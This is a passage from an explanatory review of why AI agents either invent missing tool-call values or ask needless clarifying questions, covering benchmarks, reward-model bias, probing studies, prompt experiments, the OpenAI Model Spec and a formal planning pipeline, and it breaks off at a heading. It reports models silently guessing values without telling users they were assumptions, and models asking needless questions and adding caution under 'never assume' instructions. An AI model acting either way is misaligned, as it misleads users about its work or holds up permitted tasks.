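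| Chance the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Asking earns 0 in every column, so it beats guessing wherever the figure is negative.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rank "I don't know" below an answer that contains invented facts. They infer that developers who tune models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess. They support this with a proof and the survey of tests, but did not test it by changing the scoring and measuring how a model trained on it behaves.

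The argument also weakens if the user can reply. A model that asks for the period, gets an answer and then fetches the right report can still earn the full point, which is better than a 30% chance of it. Guessing scores better only if asking ends the task or counts as a failure, as it can on the Berkeley leaderboard. Liu and Han's experiment with GPT-5.4 shows that the leaderboard's score rewards reluctance to ask, but not that such scores caused this reluctance in today's models.

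### Raters who see one reply

Developers also train models on human preferences. Typically, raters compare two replies, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then train the main model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The raters usually see the conversation so far and judge only the next reply. A question can look like unfinished work next to a complete answer, even if the answer rests on a wrong assumption about what the user wanted.

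Herlihy, Neville and colleagues propose this explanation in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, and add that raters may not want what users want. They also found that GPT-4 usually answered directly even when a request left out facts needed for a good answer. That finding establishes the behaviour, but the raters' role in it is still a conjecture.

Tests of reward models come a little closer to the cause. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared direct answers with the same answers prefixed by a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". A good reward model should prefer a wrong answer that expresses doubt to the same answer stated directly, but all the reward models tested tended to prefer the direct version. This is only indirect evidence about asking, because expressing doubt is different from asking a question.

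Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, rated clarifying questions by what happened after the model asked them. They used factual questions, many of them ambiguous, and simulated a user for each correct answer. The model asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied, and the model gave each one a final answer. A clarifying question rated highly if many users got the answer they were looking for. For comparison, an existing reward model, trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies, rated the same clarifying questions without the turns that followed.

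The table shows how well each system's final answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100 (the F1 score).

| System | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, before training on ratings | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained on single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on ratings of the outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

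Single-reply ratings helped Llama 2 a little and made almost no difference to the other two models. Outcome ratings improved all three by 5 to 7 points. Because the last three systems ask every time, the comparison shows which ratings lead to better questions, but not whether single-reply ratings discourage asking.

Zhang, Knox and Choi also trained models that could choose between asking a clarifying question and answering. After training on outcomes, the Llama 2 version asked for clarification on 56% of questions, up from 12%, and its score rose from 21.3 to 24.3. They did not compare it with a version trained on single-reply ratings. The model was only slightly better than random at choosing when to ask. Its choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for asking at random equally often.

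Some of the gains may also come from the simulated users. Always asking helped even on unambiguous questions, which should need little clarification. Llama 3 scored 42.9 on these when it asked first after training on outcomes, and 31.2 when it answered at once. The simulated user knows the target answer, and its replies could still hold hints even though the researchers threw out those that contained the answer. No human raters took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether people's preference for quick answers makes models invent values.

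### Guesses that are often right

People often leave out what they expect the listener to work out. Someone who asks a colleague for "the previous quarter" doesn't want to be asked which year. Herlihy and colleagues point out that this can be rational because spelling everything out takes effort. A model that fills in these gaps is usually being helpful. On this view, models invent values when they apply the same habit to requests whose context leaves several possible answers. This may also be why vague wording leads them to guess so confidently.

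Inventing a value often works, as it did on LHAW's benign tasks. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested a model on dialogues in which it had to work out what a phrase referred to. A version that never asked was right 79.2% of the time. That average includes many clear cases, so it doesn't show how often guesses on ambiguous ones were right.

The same model did no better when it was free to ask. It asked a question in 51.9% of the clear cases and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones, and its accuracy was 78.2%. Because each question carried a penalty, its overall reward fell from 0.584 to 0.486. If a model is this poor at choosing when to ask, training that rewards results will at first push it to stop asking altogether. It would have to learn when to ask before asking could increase its reward.

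Nobody has cleanly separated this cause from the others, and doing so would be hard because the same tendency produces both useful inferences and invented values.

### Does the model notice the gap?

A model might invent a value because it fails to detect that one is missing, or it might detect the gap and fill it anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to distinguish these two causes using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When they asked ten models to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most correctly flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models were instead given the same questions to respond to, they almost always answered. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

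The gap between judging and acting is real but smaller than those figures suggest. Most of the models were noticeably worse at recognising unambiguous questions than ambiguous ones, so part of their success came from calling too many questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and recognised at most 27% of the ambiguous questions. The models are also old, the newest being GPT-4.1, and the questions involved no tools. In Treviño and colleagues' tests with tools, models of a similar age often failed to notice that information was missing, even when asked directly.

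Su and Cardie also found that giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The passages seem to act as a sign that the question has an answer. If the same holds for tool calling, a model given plenty of search results may be less likely to identify what information is still missing.

### Looking for the gap inside the model

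Another approach is to look at the model's internal activity. For each piece of text a model processes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from these numbers without changing the model. For example, *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) trains probes on the hidden state at the end of a tool call to predict whether the call is wrong.

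Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, used probes to test whether models register that a question can't be answered. They ran each question through six models, recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a probe to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They used two datasets for each of three kinds of missing information:

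- **Missing from the question:** a maths problem that leaves out a quantity.
- **Missing from the supplied text:** a passage that doesn't contain the answer.
- **Unknown to anyone:** questions such as "Did we invent math or discover it?"

The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen unanswerable question higher than a randomly chosen answerable one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means the probe tends to score answerable questions higher.

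Probes trained and tested on the same dataset averaged between 0.94 and 0.98 for each model. For the maths problems and passages, the probes clearly picked up more than wording. One maths dataset consists of pairs of almost identical problems, and a classifier that saw only the words scored 0.24 on it. The questions that nobody can answer were much easier to spot by wording alone, because the answerable questions came from a different source.

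Probes also worked across datasets of the same kind. A probe trained on one set of maths problems scored 0.77 to 0.97 on the other, and probes for passages scored 0.77 to 0.90. Between different kinds, scores depended heavily on the model and the layer. With one choice of layers, transfer between the maths problems and one of the passage datasets ranged from 0.38 to 0.94. Probes for unknowable questions scored close to chance on one of the maths datasets, but this contrast weakened in several models once the researchers removed the effects of wording, so it is unclear whether models represent the three kinds separately.

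A maths problem without a needed quantity resembles a tool call without a required value, but none of the six datasets involves tools. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) has the closest result for tools, though it concerns whether a task needs a tool rather than whether a required value is missing. Its probes predicted this need with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, even when the model failed to act on it.

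The probes transferred poorly to dialogue. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which the user reveals one detail per message, and marked where the model has enough information to answer. In the layers where they worked best on single questions, the probes scored only 0.20 to 0.55 for three of the four models tested. They typically classified the conversation as answerable one or two messages too early.

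Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored about 0.93, but position in the conversation predicted the answer equally well, since later messages are more likely to complete the request. At any fixed position, the probes averaged about 0.80, and a simple classifier given only the user's words did just as well. So for dialogue, the probes detected no information in the hidden states beyond what was already in the text.

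### Using the probe to trigger questions

Kamiński and colleagues then used the dialogue probes to decide when to ask. Whenever a probe indicated that something was missing, they told the model to ask one clarifying question, and a simulated user supplied a missing detail. They compared this method with several alternatives, including a trigger that used the true labels and so always fired at the right time. The figures are the percentage of conversations that ended in a correct result.

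| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Model told to ask when unsure | 75.9 | 81.1 | 45.9 | 76.6 |
| Recap of the user's messages before the final answer | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |
| Questions triggered by the probe | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| Questions triggered by the true labels | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
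| Questions at random, equally often | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |

The probe timed its questions well, with 74% to 88% coming when something was missing, compared with 54% to 58% for random questions. Yet only two models clearly did better with the probe than with no intervention. It made Qwen worse and had no clear effect on Ministral. Perfect timing would have added less than 8 points, so the main problem was how the models used the replies. Repeating the user's messages worked better than the probe for Qwen and Granite, and about as well or better for the other two.

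A probe may help more with tool calls than it did in these conversations. It cut the share of conversations with a premature answer from 92–99% to 23–69%. Those answers did little harm because the models could revise them as more details arrived, but an agent can't as easily undo a share purchase or a sent email.

On single questions, using the probe to make the model decline raised the share of correct responses by 15 to 21 points. A one-line instruction to decline unanswerable questions outperformed the probe by 5 to 9 points. If models can act on missing information when told to, reading their hidden states may add little.

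### Do hidden states hold more than the model says?

It is unsettled whether a model's hidden states identify true answers better than its output probabilities do. *Correctness Is a Direction*, an earlier draft by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), reported that hidden states were far better, but the current version, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Even the earlier draft found that using hidden states to choose among a model's freely written answers lowered accuracy from 36.0% to 35.3%.

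Other recent work mostly supports the revised view. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a probe predicted a model's mistakes with a score of 0.58 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. The probability the model assigned to its answer being correct scored 0.72 to 0.84, and the average failure rate of five other models on the same question scored 0.86 to 0.93. Much of what the probe detected was therefore probably the difficulty of the question. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues likewise found in *Masked by Consensus* that, on standard tests, probes of a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness no better than probes of other models did.

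Some probes may only detect what is already visible in the answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that a classifier using ten features of a model's written answer matched or beat probes of its hidden states. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that hidden states do add some information beyond the output, but the AUROC gains were small, between 0.002 and 0.06.

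Most of these studies test whether a model can detect that its answer is wrong, which is harder than noticing that a user gave no date. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about 3 percentage points, but they did encode whether the model would refuse or make something up. Correctness depends on the outside world, which the model may have no information about, while refusal depends on the model itself. Whether a date is missing depends on the conversation and the schema, which are both in the model's input. That may be why probes did so well on the maths problems.

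## Why do models ask questions that nobody needs?

A model may ask a needless question because it fails to recognize that it already has the value or could get it, or because its instructions encourage it to ask. The best evidence concerns instructions. In one experiment, researchers let five models ask one question, and the models did so on 33% to 100% of tasks that had no missing information. When instructed to ask only if necessary, they asked on at most 8% of these tasks. Cutting needless questions without also losing useful ones is harder.

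### Failing to see that a value is available

A schema lists optional parameters alongside required ones, and a model that treats them all as required will ask about every one. For the profit and loss report, it might ask which output format the user wants, even though the tool has a default. When writing calls, some of the models in *SilentProbe* similarly filled in search fields that the task didn't need.

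Sometimes a tool's schema causes the needless question. One QuickBooks tool requires both a start date and an end date, so a model that correctly follows the schema will ask the user for the period, even though the accounting system could have supplied it.

A model may also ask because the user gave a value in a different form from the one the tool needs. A user who says "March to May 2023" has given both dates, but the tool may need 03/01/2023 and 05/31/2023. If the model is unsure whether the period includes all of March and all of May, it may ask for the exact dates.

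Asking also takes less planning than looking something up. In the example of booking a room for Jack, the model can immediately detect that his employee number is missing. To avoid a question, it has to find the right lookup tool, call it and copy the result into the booking, and it could ask the user instead at any of these steps.

These explanations are plausible, but the available counts don't distinguish between them. In *PersonaCUABench*, roughly half of the agents' questions were about a requirement the user had already stated. The agents may have had trouble converting a value, lost a detail along the way, or asked for confirmation out of habit.

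### Losing track of what the user said

A model can lose a value the user gave even though the whole conversation is still in its input. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) traced such values inside eight language models, using MultiWOZ and a similar dialogue collection, SGD. They trained probes to identify a value from the models' hidden states. At the words where the user gave the value, the probes were right 96% to 99% of the time. Three turns later, just before the model wrote a database query, they were right only 18% to 31% of the time.

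The value had not disappeared. When the researchers supplied the name of the slot, as if the model had begun to fill it in, the probes' accuracy rose to between 62% and 94%. This suggests one way a needless question could arise. Before it writes the label "start_date", a model has to choose between asking the user and making the call, and the date the user gave may become prominent only once the model has written the label. This is speculation, since Dokme and Heck studied database queries, not questions to the user. A model may also be able to use a value that a probe can't find.

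Their study of errors gives firmer evidence that models fail to use what they have. One small model, Qwen-7B, left 687 of the users' requirements out of its queries. The researchers divided these omissions according to what they could detect in the model:

| What the researchers found | Omissions |
|---|---|
| The model did not register that the slot was in use | 230 |
| It registered the slot but favoured a wrong value | 38 |
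| It registered the slot and did not favour a wrong value, but still left it out | 197 |
| Unclear | 222 |

In the 197 cases, the model seems to have had the information it needed. Dokme and Heck also built a program that edits the model's query, taking the missing values from the text of the conversation. Across five models, this raised the share of exactly correct queries from 32% to 62%.

Models have more trouble keeping track of a request when the user changes a value. The old and new values both remain readable inside the model and continue to affect what it does. Four turns after a change, four of the eight models depended more on the user's original mention of the old value than on the mention of the new one. Such a model might ask which date applies after the user has already settled it.

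Larger models are better at tracking which value is current. Dokme and Heck wrote pairs of dialogues that differed only in a final cue about which of two values was current. Qwen-7B chose the right value in both dialogues for 3% of the pairs, while Llama-70B did so for 72%. The best current models are more capable than either of these, so losing track is probably a smaller cause of their needless questions.

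### Instructions that invite questions

A developer who has seen a model make up a customer's name may tell it never to assume anything. Taken literally, that instruction rules out sound inferences and documented defaults as well as guesses. A model that obeys it will ask which quarter "the previous quarter" means, or which output format to use. Even without such an instruction, some models ask more readily than others. GPT-5.2, for example, asked many questions on LHAW. Training can also make a model overcautious.

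In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested how much the instruction matters. They gave agents a dataset and asked them to build a statistical model and submit its predictions. For each task, they made an ambiguous version and kept the complete original for comparison.

In 51 of the tasks, the ambiguous version leaves unclear what the agent should predict. In one original task, the agent has to predict the number of bikes people rent each hour, which the training data gives in a column called "count". In the ambiguous version, this column is called "val_1", an invented column called "val_2" sits beside it, and the description refers to the target only as a "value". The invented column contains the real column's values in a different order, and on most tasks it is about as easy to predict as the real one. Six methods of guessing the right column, some of which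 used language models, were right 49% to 63% of the time, and none was clearly better than chance.

The other 61 tasks leave the objective unclear, meaning how the organisers score predictions. In one task, the agent must say whether aerial photographs contain a cactus. The original version names AUROC, the ranking measure described earlier, as the scoring rule, so the agent should submit probabilities. The ambiguous version mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure for this task", so an agent might submit yes-or-no answers instead.

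Agents that couldn't ask questions usually made a choice without telling the user. They predicted the wrong column on 39% to 63% of the ambiguous target tasks. Gemini 3 Flash noted the ambiguity in its working on 64% of these runs, but never told the user that its choice was an assumption they could change.

In the main comparison, each agent could look through the data and then write one question of up to 50 words, or "NONE". Another language model answered truthfully, but only what the agent had literally asked. All five models scored higher on both sets of tasks when they could ask. For example, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.61 on the original target tasks, 0.32 on the ambiguous versions and 0.52 when it could ask.

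What a model asks matters too. GPT-5.4 asked a question on 94% of the ambiguous target tasks but predicted the right column on only 71%. Gemini 3 Flash asked about as often and predicted the right column on 96%. Some of GPT-5.4's questions were probably about something other than the column, so the answers would not have mentioned it.

### Permissive and conservative instructions

Stoisser and colleagues compared two sets of instructions. The permissive version told the agent that it could ask exactly one clarifying question or write "NONE". The conservative version also told the agent to ask only if the prompt and data were not enough to solve the task, and to write "NONE" if the task was complete or the agent could infer the answer. It also stated that needless questions carried a penalty. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each model asked a question.

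| Tasks | Model | Permissive, ambiguous | Permissive, complete | Conservative, ambiguous | Conservative, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Gemini 3 Flash | 98 | 88 | 96 | 2 |
| Target | GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 | 98 | 51 | 8 |
| Target | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 2 |
| Target | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 51 | 94 | 0 |
| Target | GPT-5.4 | 94 | 65 | 33 | 4 |
| Objective | Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 95 | 16 | 5 |
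| Objective | GPT-5.4 Nano | 79 | 87 | 0 | 5 |
| Objective | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Objective | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 33 | 70 | 0 |
| Objective | GPT-5.4 | 100 | 87 | 0 | 0 |

Under the permissive instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question on every task, complete or not. Under the conservative one, it asked on 5% of the objective tasks, and the rate was the same for ambiguous and unambiguous tasks. In both cases, a user couldn't tell from whether it asked a question if the task was missing something.

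To find out what the needless questions were about, the researchers had a language model classify the runs on complete tasks under the permissive instruction. A "style" question is about the user's taste. A "restating" question is a request for something already in the prompt or the data. An "out of scope" question is a request for advice on how to build the model, or a question about requirements that are not part of the task. Each cell shows two percentages of all runs, the first for the target tasks and the second for the objective tasks.

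| Model | No question | Real gap | Style | Restating | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 / 5 | 2 / 3 | 14 / 3 | 6 / 3 | 67 / 85 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 2 / 21 | 0 / 0 | 61 / 41 | 10 / 17 | 27 / 21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 88 / 62 | 4 / 5 | 8 / 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49 / 67 | 6 / 0 | 10 / 5 | 2 / 3 | 33 / 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 13 | 0 / 0 | 51 / 62 | 8 / 0 | 6 / 25 |

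The Claude and GPT models mostly asked about taste, and the Gemini models mostly asked about things out of scope. Few questions were about something the agent already had, so lost values and missed lookups can't explain most of them. More likely, the agents found something to ask because they were offered an answer and the permissive instruction mentions no downside to asking. An agent that wrote "NONE" also couldn't come back later with a question. Many people would ask something on those terms too.

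These rates are therefore a poor guide to how often agents ask questions without being invited to. On the Berkeley test's complete conversations, the models that Kovalenko and Redchych ran asked a question instead of making a call on at most 4% of turns.

Some of the out-of-scope questions might be needed outside the experiment. On the objective tasks, for example, the model that answered questions was instructed to refuse any about whether the agent could use outside data or pretrained models. Someone commissioning this kind of work may well have a view on that.

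### Does wording only change how much a model asks?

Stoisser and colleagues conclude that wording changes how often a model asks questions but doesn't reliably improve its decisions about when to ask. Readers can check this by calculating decision accuracy from their ask rates, counting a question as holding back and no question as acting.

| Model | Target, permissive | Target, conservative | Objective, permissive | Objective, conservative |
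|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.0 | 97.0 | 50.0 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 51.0 | 71.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0 | 82.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5 | 97.0 | 83.5 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 56.5 | 50.0 |

The conclusion fits the objective tasks well, where the five models average 57% under the permissive instruction and 58% under the conservative one. It also fits GPT-5.4 on the target tasks, where the conservative instruction cut both its useful and its needless questions by 61 points.

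It doesn't fit the other four models on the target tasks. Gemini 3 Flash went from asking questions on 88% of the complete tasks to 2%, while its rate of useful questions fell only from 98% to 96%, a difference of one task. That is a large improvement for anyone using the model. Stoisser and colleagues' combined score rose from 0.21 to 0.97.

One defence of the conclusion is that Gemini 3 Flash could always tell the two versions apart, and the conservative instruction only raised its threshold for asking. The figures are consistent with this. But if so, the model's ability to detect ambiguity was never the problem on these tasks, and a few sentences in the prompt were enough to fix its behaviour.

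The difference between the two sets of tasks may come from the conservative instruction, which allows a question only if the prompt and data aren't enough to solve the task. An agent that finds two unlabelled columns can't tell which one to predict, so its situation clearly meets that condition. But if the scoring rule is missing, the agent can pick a common one and finish the task, so it could reasonably decide that it has no grounds to ask. An instruction to ask whenever the answer would change the submission might work better when the scoring rule is missing, but the experiment didn't include one.

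Gemini 3.1 Pro often detected the missing scoring rule. Under the conservative instruction, it asked questions on 70% of the ambiguous objective tasks and on none of the complete ones. Yet when it could not ask, its working never mentioned the gap. Stoisser and colleagues take this as evidence that models fail to detect this kind of ambiguity, but Gemini's questions suggest that a model may not look for a gap until someone gives it a reason to.

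The prompts that Liu and Han, Kamiński and colleagues, and Pu and colleagues tried also had mixed results, and none clearly reduced both errors. But when Liu and Han told Gemma 4 31B to ask before guessing, one error fell far more than the other rose, as happened with the conservative instruction for Gemini 3 Flash.

Prompting is therefore worth trying first, because it takes little effort and sometimes works very well. Its effect depends on the model and on what information is missing, so developers need to test a new instruction on both complete and incomplete requests. They could also replace "never assume" with a list of the sources a value may come from, such as the user's words, a lookup or a documented default. That would remove the conflict between avoiding guesses and using information the model already has.

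### What developers tell their models

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec, whose current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how earlier conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what the user wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

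This guidance favours inference over questions when the answer is already in the user's history, but it also allows them. Under the new text, as summarised in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model should cover several readings of an ambiguous request if it can, seek clarification as needed, and check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says it wants neither a model that "follows instructions only literally" nor one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The passage is about human intentions in general, but it applies fairly well to tool calls. An overly literal model will ask for anything the user didn't spell out, and one that decides privately will fill in the missing value itself.

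Earlier versions of the Model Spec were more direct about asking, but no more precise. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) includes "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" in its list of default behaviours. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" from the 2025 revision. A later version (OpenAI, 2025) told models to work out which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals". Its example was a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. OpenAI has since replaced the list of risks that contained this advice.

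The advice to state assumptions can conflict with part of the new guidance. As Mowshowitz describes it, the model should work what it knows about the user into its answer "silently or naturally" when possible. This spares people a question and a reminder of everything the model remembers. But if an agent silently takes a customer's name from an old conversation, the user has no chance to correct it before the call runs.

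Mowshowitz contrasts the rules of action in OpenAI's document with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. According to Anthropic's guide to tool use, Opus is more likely than Sonnet to ask for a missing value, so a developer who switches between them may change the balance between invented values and needless questions without changing the prompt.

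Instructions that use words like "necessary" and "appropriate" leave the model to decide when a question is needed, which is the hardest part. In *Ambig-DS*, the models' behaviour depended on what they counted as necessary, and most treated a missing scoring rule as not worth a question. Stoisser and colleagues advise users to state the target, the scoring rule and the form of the output at the start to avoid this problem.

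## How does a formal representation of the request reduce both errors?

Developers can have a program, rather than the model, decide when to ask the user for more information. The model records only what the request contains in a form the program can read, called an intermediate representation, and the program works out what is missing. In the most direct test of this design, Agarwal and colleagues at Intuit raised GPT-4's success rate from 56% to 97% on complete requests and from 3% to 97% on incomplete ones. This is good evidence that the design works on simple accounting requests, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 did badly without it, because the scoring may have counted some of its correct questions as failures. The design can still fail if the model invents a value while recording the request, because the program treats that value as fact.

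### From a request to a plan

Take the request "Profit and loss report", which gives no dates. The pipeline handles it in four steps.

1. The language model receives the request along with a list of nine goals, such as getting a report or creating an invoice, and the information each goal requires. It writes down the user's goal and whatever required information the request contains. Here it writes a single fact, `_goal(x, goal_1)`, which means that the user wants something, x, and that x is a report on profits or earnings. It writes nothing about the period.
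2. A solver applies rules to the facts. The facts and rules are in answer set programming (ASP), a notation for facts and if-then rules from which a solver can derive everything that follows. One rule derives that x is a `profit_loss_report`, which is the accounting tools' own name for it. Another derives the start date from the first date of the period. Since there is no period, x gets no start date, and for the same reason it gets no end date.
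3. Ordinary code turns the result into a planning problem in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planners. The problem lists the report and its two dates, and marks which of these already have values. At this point none does. The goal is a report with both dates.
4. A planner searches for actions that reach the goal. The researchers had described each tool as an action, with the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. The report tool needs both dates to have values. A special action called `get_info_api` obtains a value from the user or another system, and it can run only if that value is missing. The planner therefore returns three actions: get the start date, get the end date and run the report.

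The table compares this with a complete request.

| Step | "Profit and loss report" | "Show me 2023 Q1 detailed expense report" |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes | The goal | The goal and the period, 01/01/2023 to 03/31/2023 |
| The rules derive | A profit and loss report | An expense report, a start date and an end date |
| The planning problem marks | Both dates as missing | Both dates as having values |
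| The plan | Get the start date, get the end date, run the report | Run the report |

The planner can't ask a question about the complete request because both dates have values, so the conditions for `get_info_api` don't hold. In plain tool calling, a model can always ask a question, even when no information is missing.

The planner can also avoid a question by using one tool's output as another tool's input. One user asks for the previous quarter's profit and loss statement, then a phone call with a representative to discuss it. The tool that arranges the call requires a topic. The model records the statement as the topic, so the planner gets the statement first and passes it to the call tool instead of asking the user what the call is about.

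The rules can also reject impossible requests. If a user asks for a report that starts in July 2024 and ends in January 2024, a rule derives an error, and the pipeline returns the error to the user instead of making a plan.

The rules also determine what counts as a value. When a user asks to contact someone, the model can record the channel as "speak", "talk", "connect", "video", "chat" or "phone", but the published rules accept only the last three. So if a user asks to "speak to a representative", the planning problem has no channel, and the planner will ask the user for one. A developer who thinks "speak" obviously means the phone can add a rule that says so, which is much more predictable than trying to change the model's behavior.

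### The results

Agarwal and colleagues tested the pipeline with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. For comparison, they gave the same models the tools directly and told them not to make assumptions and to ask for anything missing. A request counted as a success only if the plan contained the right tools with the right values, and `get_info_api` wherever a value was missing. Adding up the results for each type of request gives these totals:

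| Requests | Number | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with pipeline | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, complete | 391 | 220 (56%) | 380 (97%) | 340 (87%) | 378 (97%) |
| One goal, incomplete | 116 | 4 (3%) | 112 (97%) | 2 (2%) | 108 (93%) |
| Several goals, complete | 39 | 0 | 37 (95%) | 0 | 32 (82%) |
| Several goals, incomplete | 36 | 0 | 30 (83%) | 0 | 26 (72%) |

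The pipeline did well on both kinds of request, so it didn't avoid one error by making the other. A plan that asked for a date the user had already given would have counted as a failure. The pipeline with GPT-4 failed on only 11 of the complete single-goal requests, so it asked needless questions on at most 3% of them.

When the models worked alone, GPT-3.5 did much better than GPT-4 on complete requests, although it is the weaker model. GPT-4 called the right tool on only 228 of the 391 requests, but it got the values right on 220 of those. On the other 163, it called the wrong tool or made no call. According to Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-4 asked unnecessary questions and confused tools with overlapping functions, such as the three that produce reports. They didn't count the questions, so we know only that GPT-4 asked needless ones on at most 42% of the complete requests.

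The prompt's repeated instructions not to guess probably contributed. GPT-4 may have done worse because it followed them more closely than GPT-3.5 did.

### How much did GPT-4 really invent?

GPT-4 succeeded on only 4 of the 116 incomplete requests (3%), but the paper's more detailed results don't show that it invented values on nearly all the others. It called the right tool on 13 requests, including the 4 successes, so at most 9 were calls to the right tool with an invented value. On the other 103, it called the wrong tool or no tool. Since the prompt told it to ask for missing information, it may well have asked a sensible question on many of these. The paper doesn't explain how it scored questions in plain text, but the 3% score suggests that they counted as failures.

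The evidence that GPT-3.5 invented values is much stronger. The model called the right tool on 86 of the incomplete requests but got everything right on only 2. On the 20 incomplete requests to create an invoice, it called the right tool every time but never had the right values.

The scores of zero on requests with several goals are also suspicious. Of these 75 requests, 25 simply combined two independent tasks, yet neither model completed any of them. A model that calls tools directly often makes one call and waits for the result before making the next. If the researchers scored only its first reply, a model that had started correctly would still have been marked wrong.

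### Other limits of the test

GPT-4 wrote the requests, and the researchers picked those that seemed representative and labelled them by hand. Two-thirds of the incomplete single-goal requests are to contact someone or update a customer's details. Only two are for a profit and loss report, and none is for an expense report.

The pipeline may also have had an advantage over the models alone. Its prompt lists 60 things an invoice could be for, including "reiki session" and "furnace inspection". The researchers seem to have compiled the list from their own test requests. If so, the model could pick the right answer from the list, and results on new requests would probably be worse.

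Some of the questions that count as correct would annoy real users, because the planner relies on the tool descriptions even when they require more than the task needs. The tool for updating a customer requires a first name, last name, email address and phone number, so a user who wants to change only the phone number would also have to give the email address. Of the 33 update requests, 30 count as incomplete, and the pipeline got all of them right.

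GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are also very old models, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with current ones. The gap would probably be smaller with newer models. In Liu and Han's tests, GPT-5.4 usually acted on complete requests and refrained from acting on incomplete ones without any pipeline.

### Which part of the pipeline helps?

Agarwal and colleagues didn't test the parts separately. They acknowledge that the planner adds nothing on complete requests with one goal, because the plan is just the call itself. They partly credit the planner for the results on incomplete requests. But when there is only one goal, a much simpler program could compare the model's facts with a list of required values and ask for any that are missing. Slot-based dialogue systems already did this. The planner is more useful when one tool needs the output of another.

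The format of the facts may matter more. Unlike a call with a required start date, a list of facts is still valid if the model leaves the period out, so the model can easily omit a missing value instead of inventing one. The experiment doesn't show how much difference this makes, but a developer could easily test it by making every parameter in an ordinary schema optional and checking for empty ones afterwards.

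A planner can also introduce needless questions. In the example of booking a room for Jack, the planner could look up his employee number or ask for it with `get_info_api`. Each takes one action, and the published description of the tools gives neither a cost, so the planner could choose either. If the lookup took two actions, asking would be the shorter plan. Agarwal and colleagues mention that developers can assign costs to actions. Giving questions a high cost would make the planner ask only when it has no other way to get the value.

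The pipeline calls the language model once for each request, and the solver and the planner together take less than 1% of the total time. With GPT-4, a request took 3 to 5 seconds. Most of the effort is in describing the tools, which the researchers did by hand. The prompt also has to list every goal, so it could become too long for a system with many tools.

### When the model records the wrong thing

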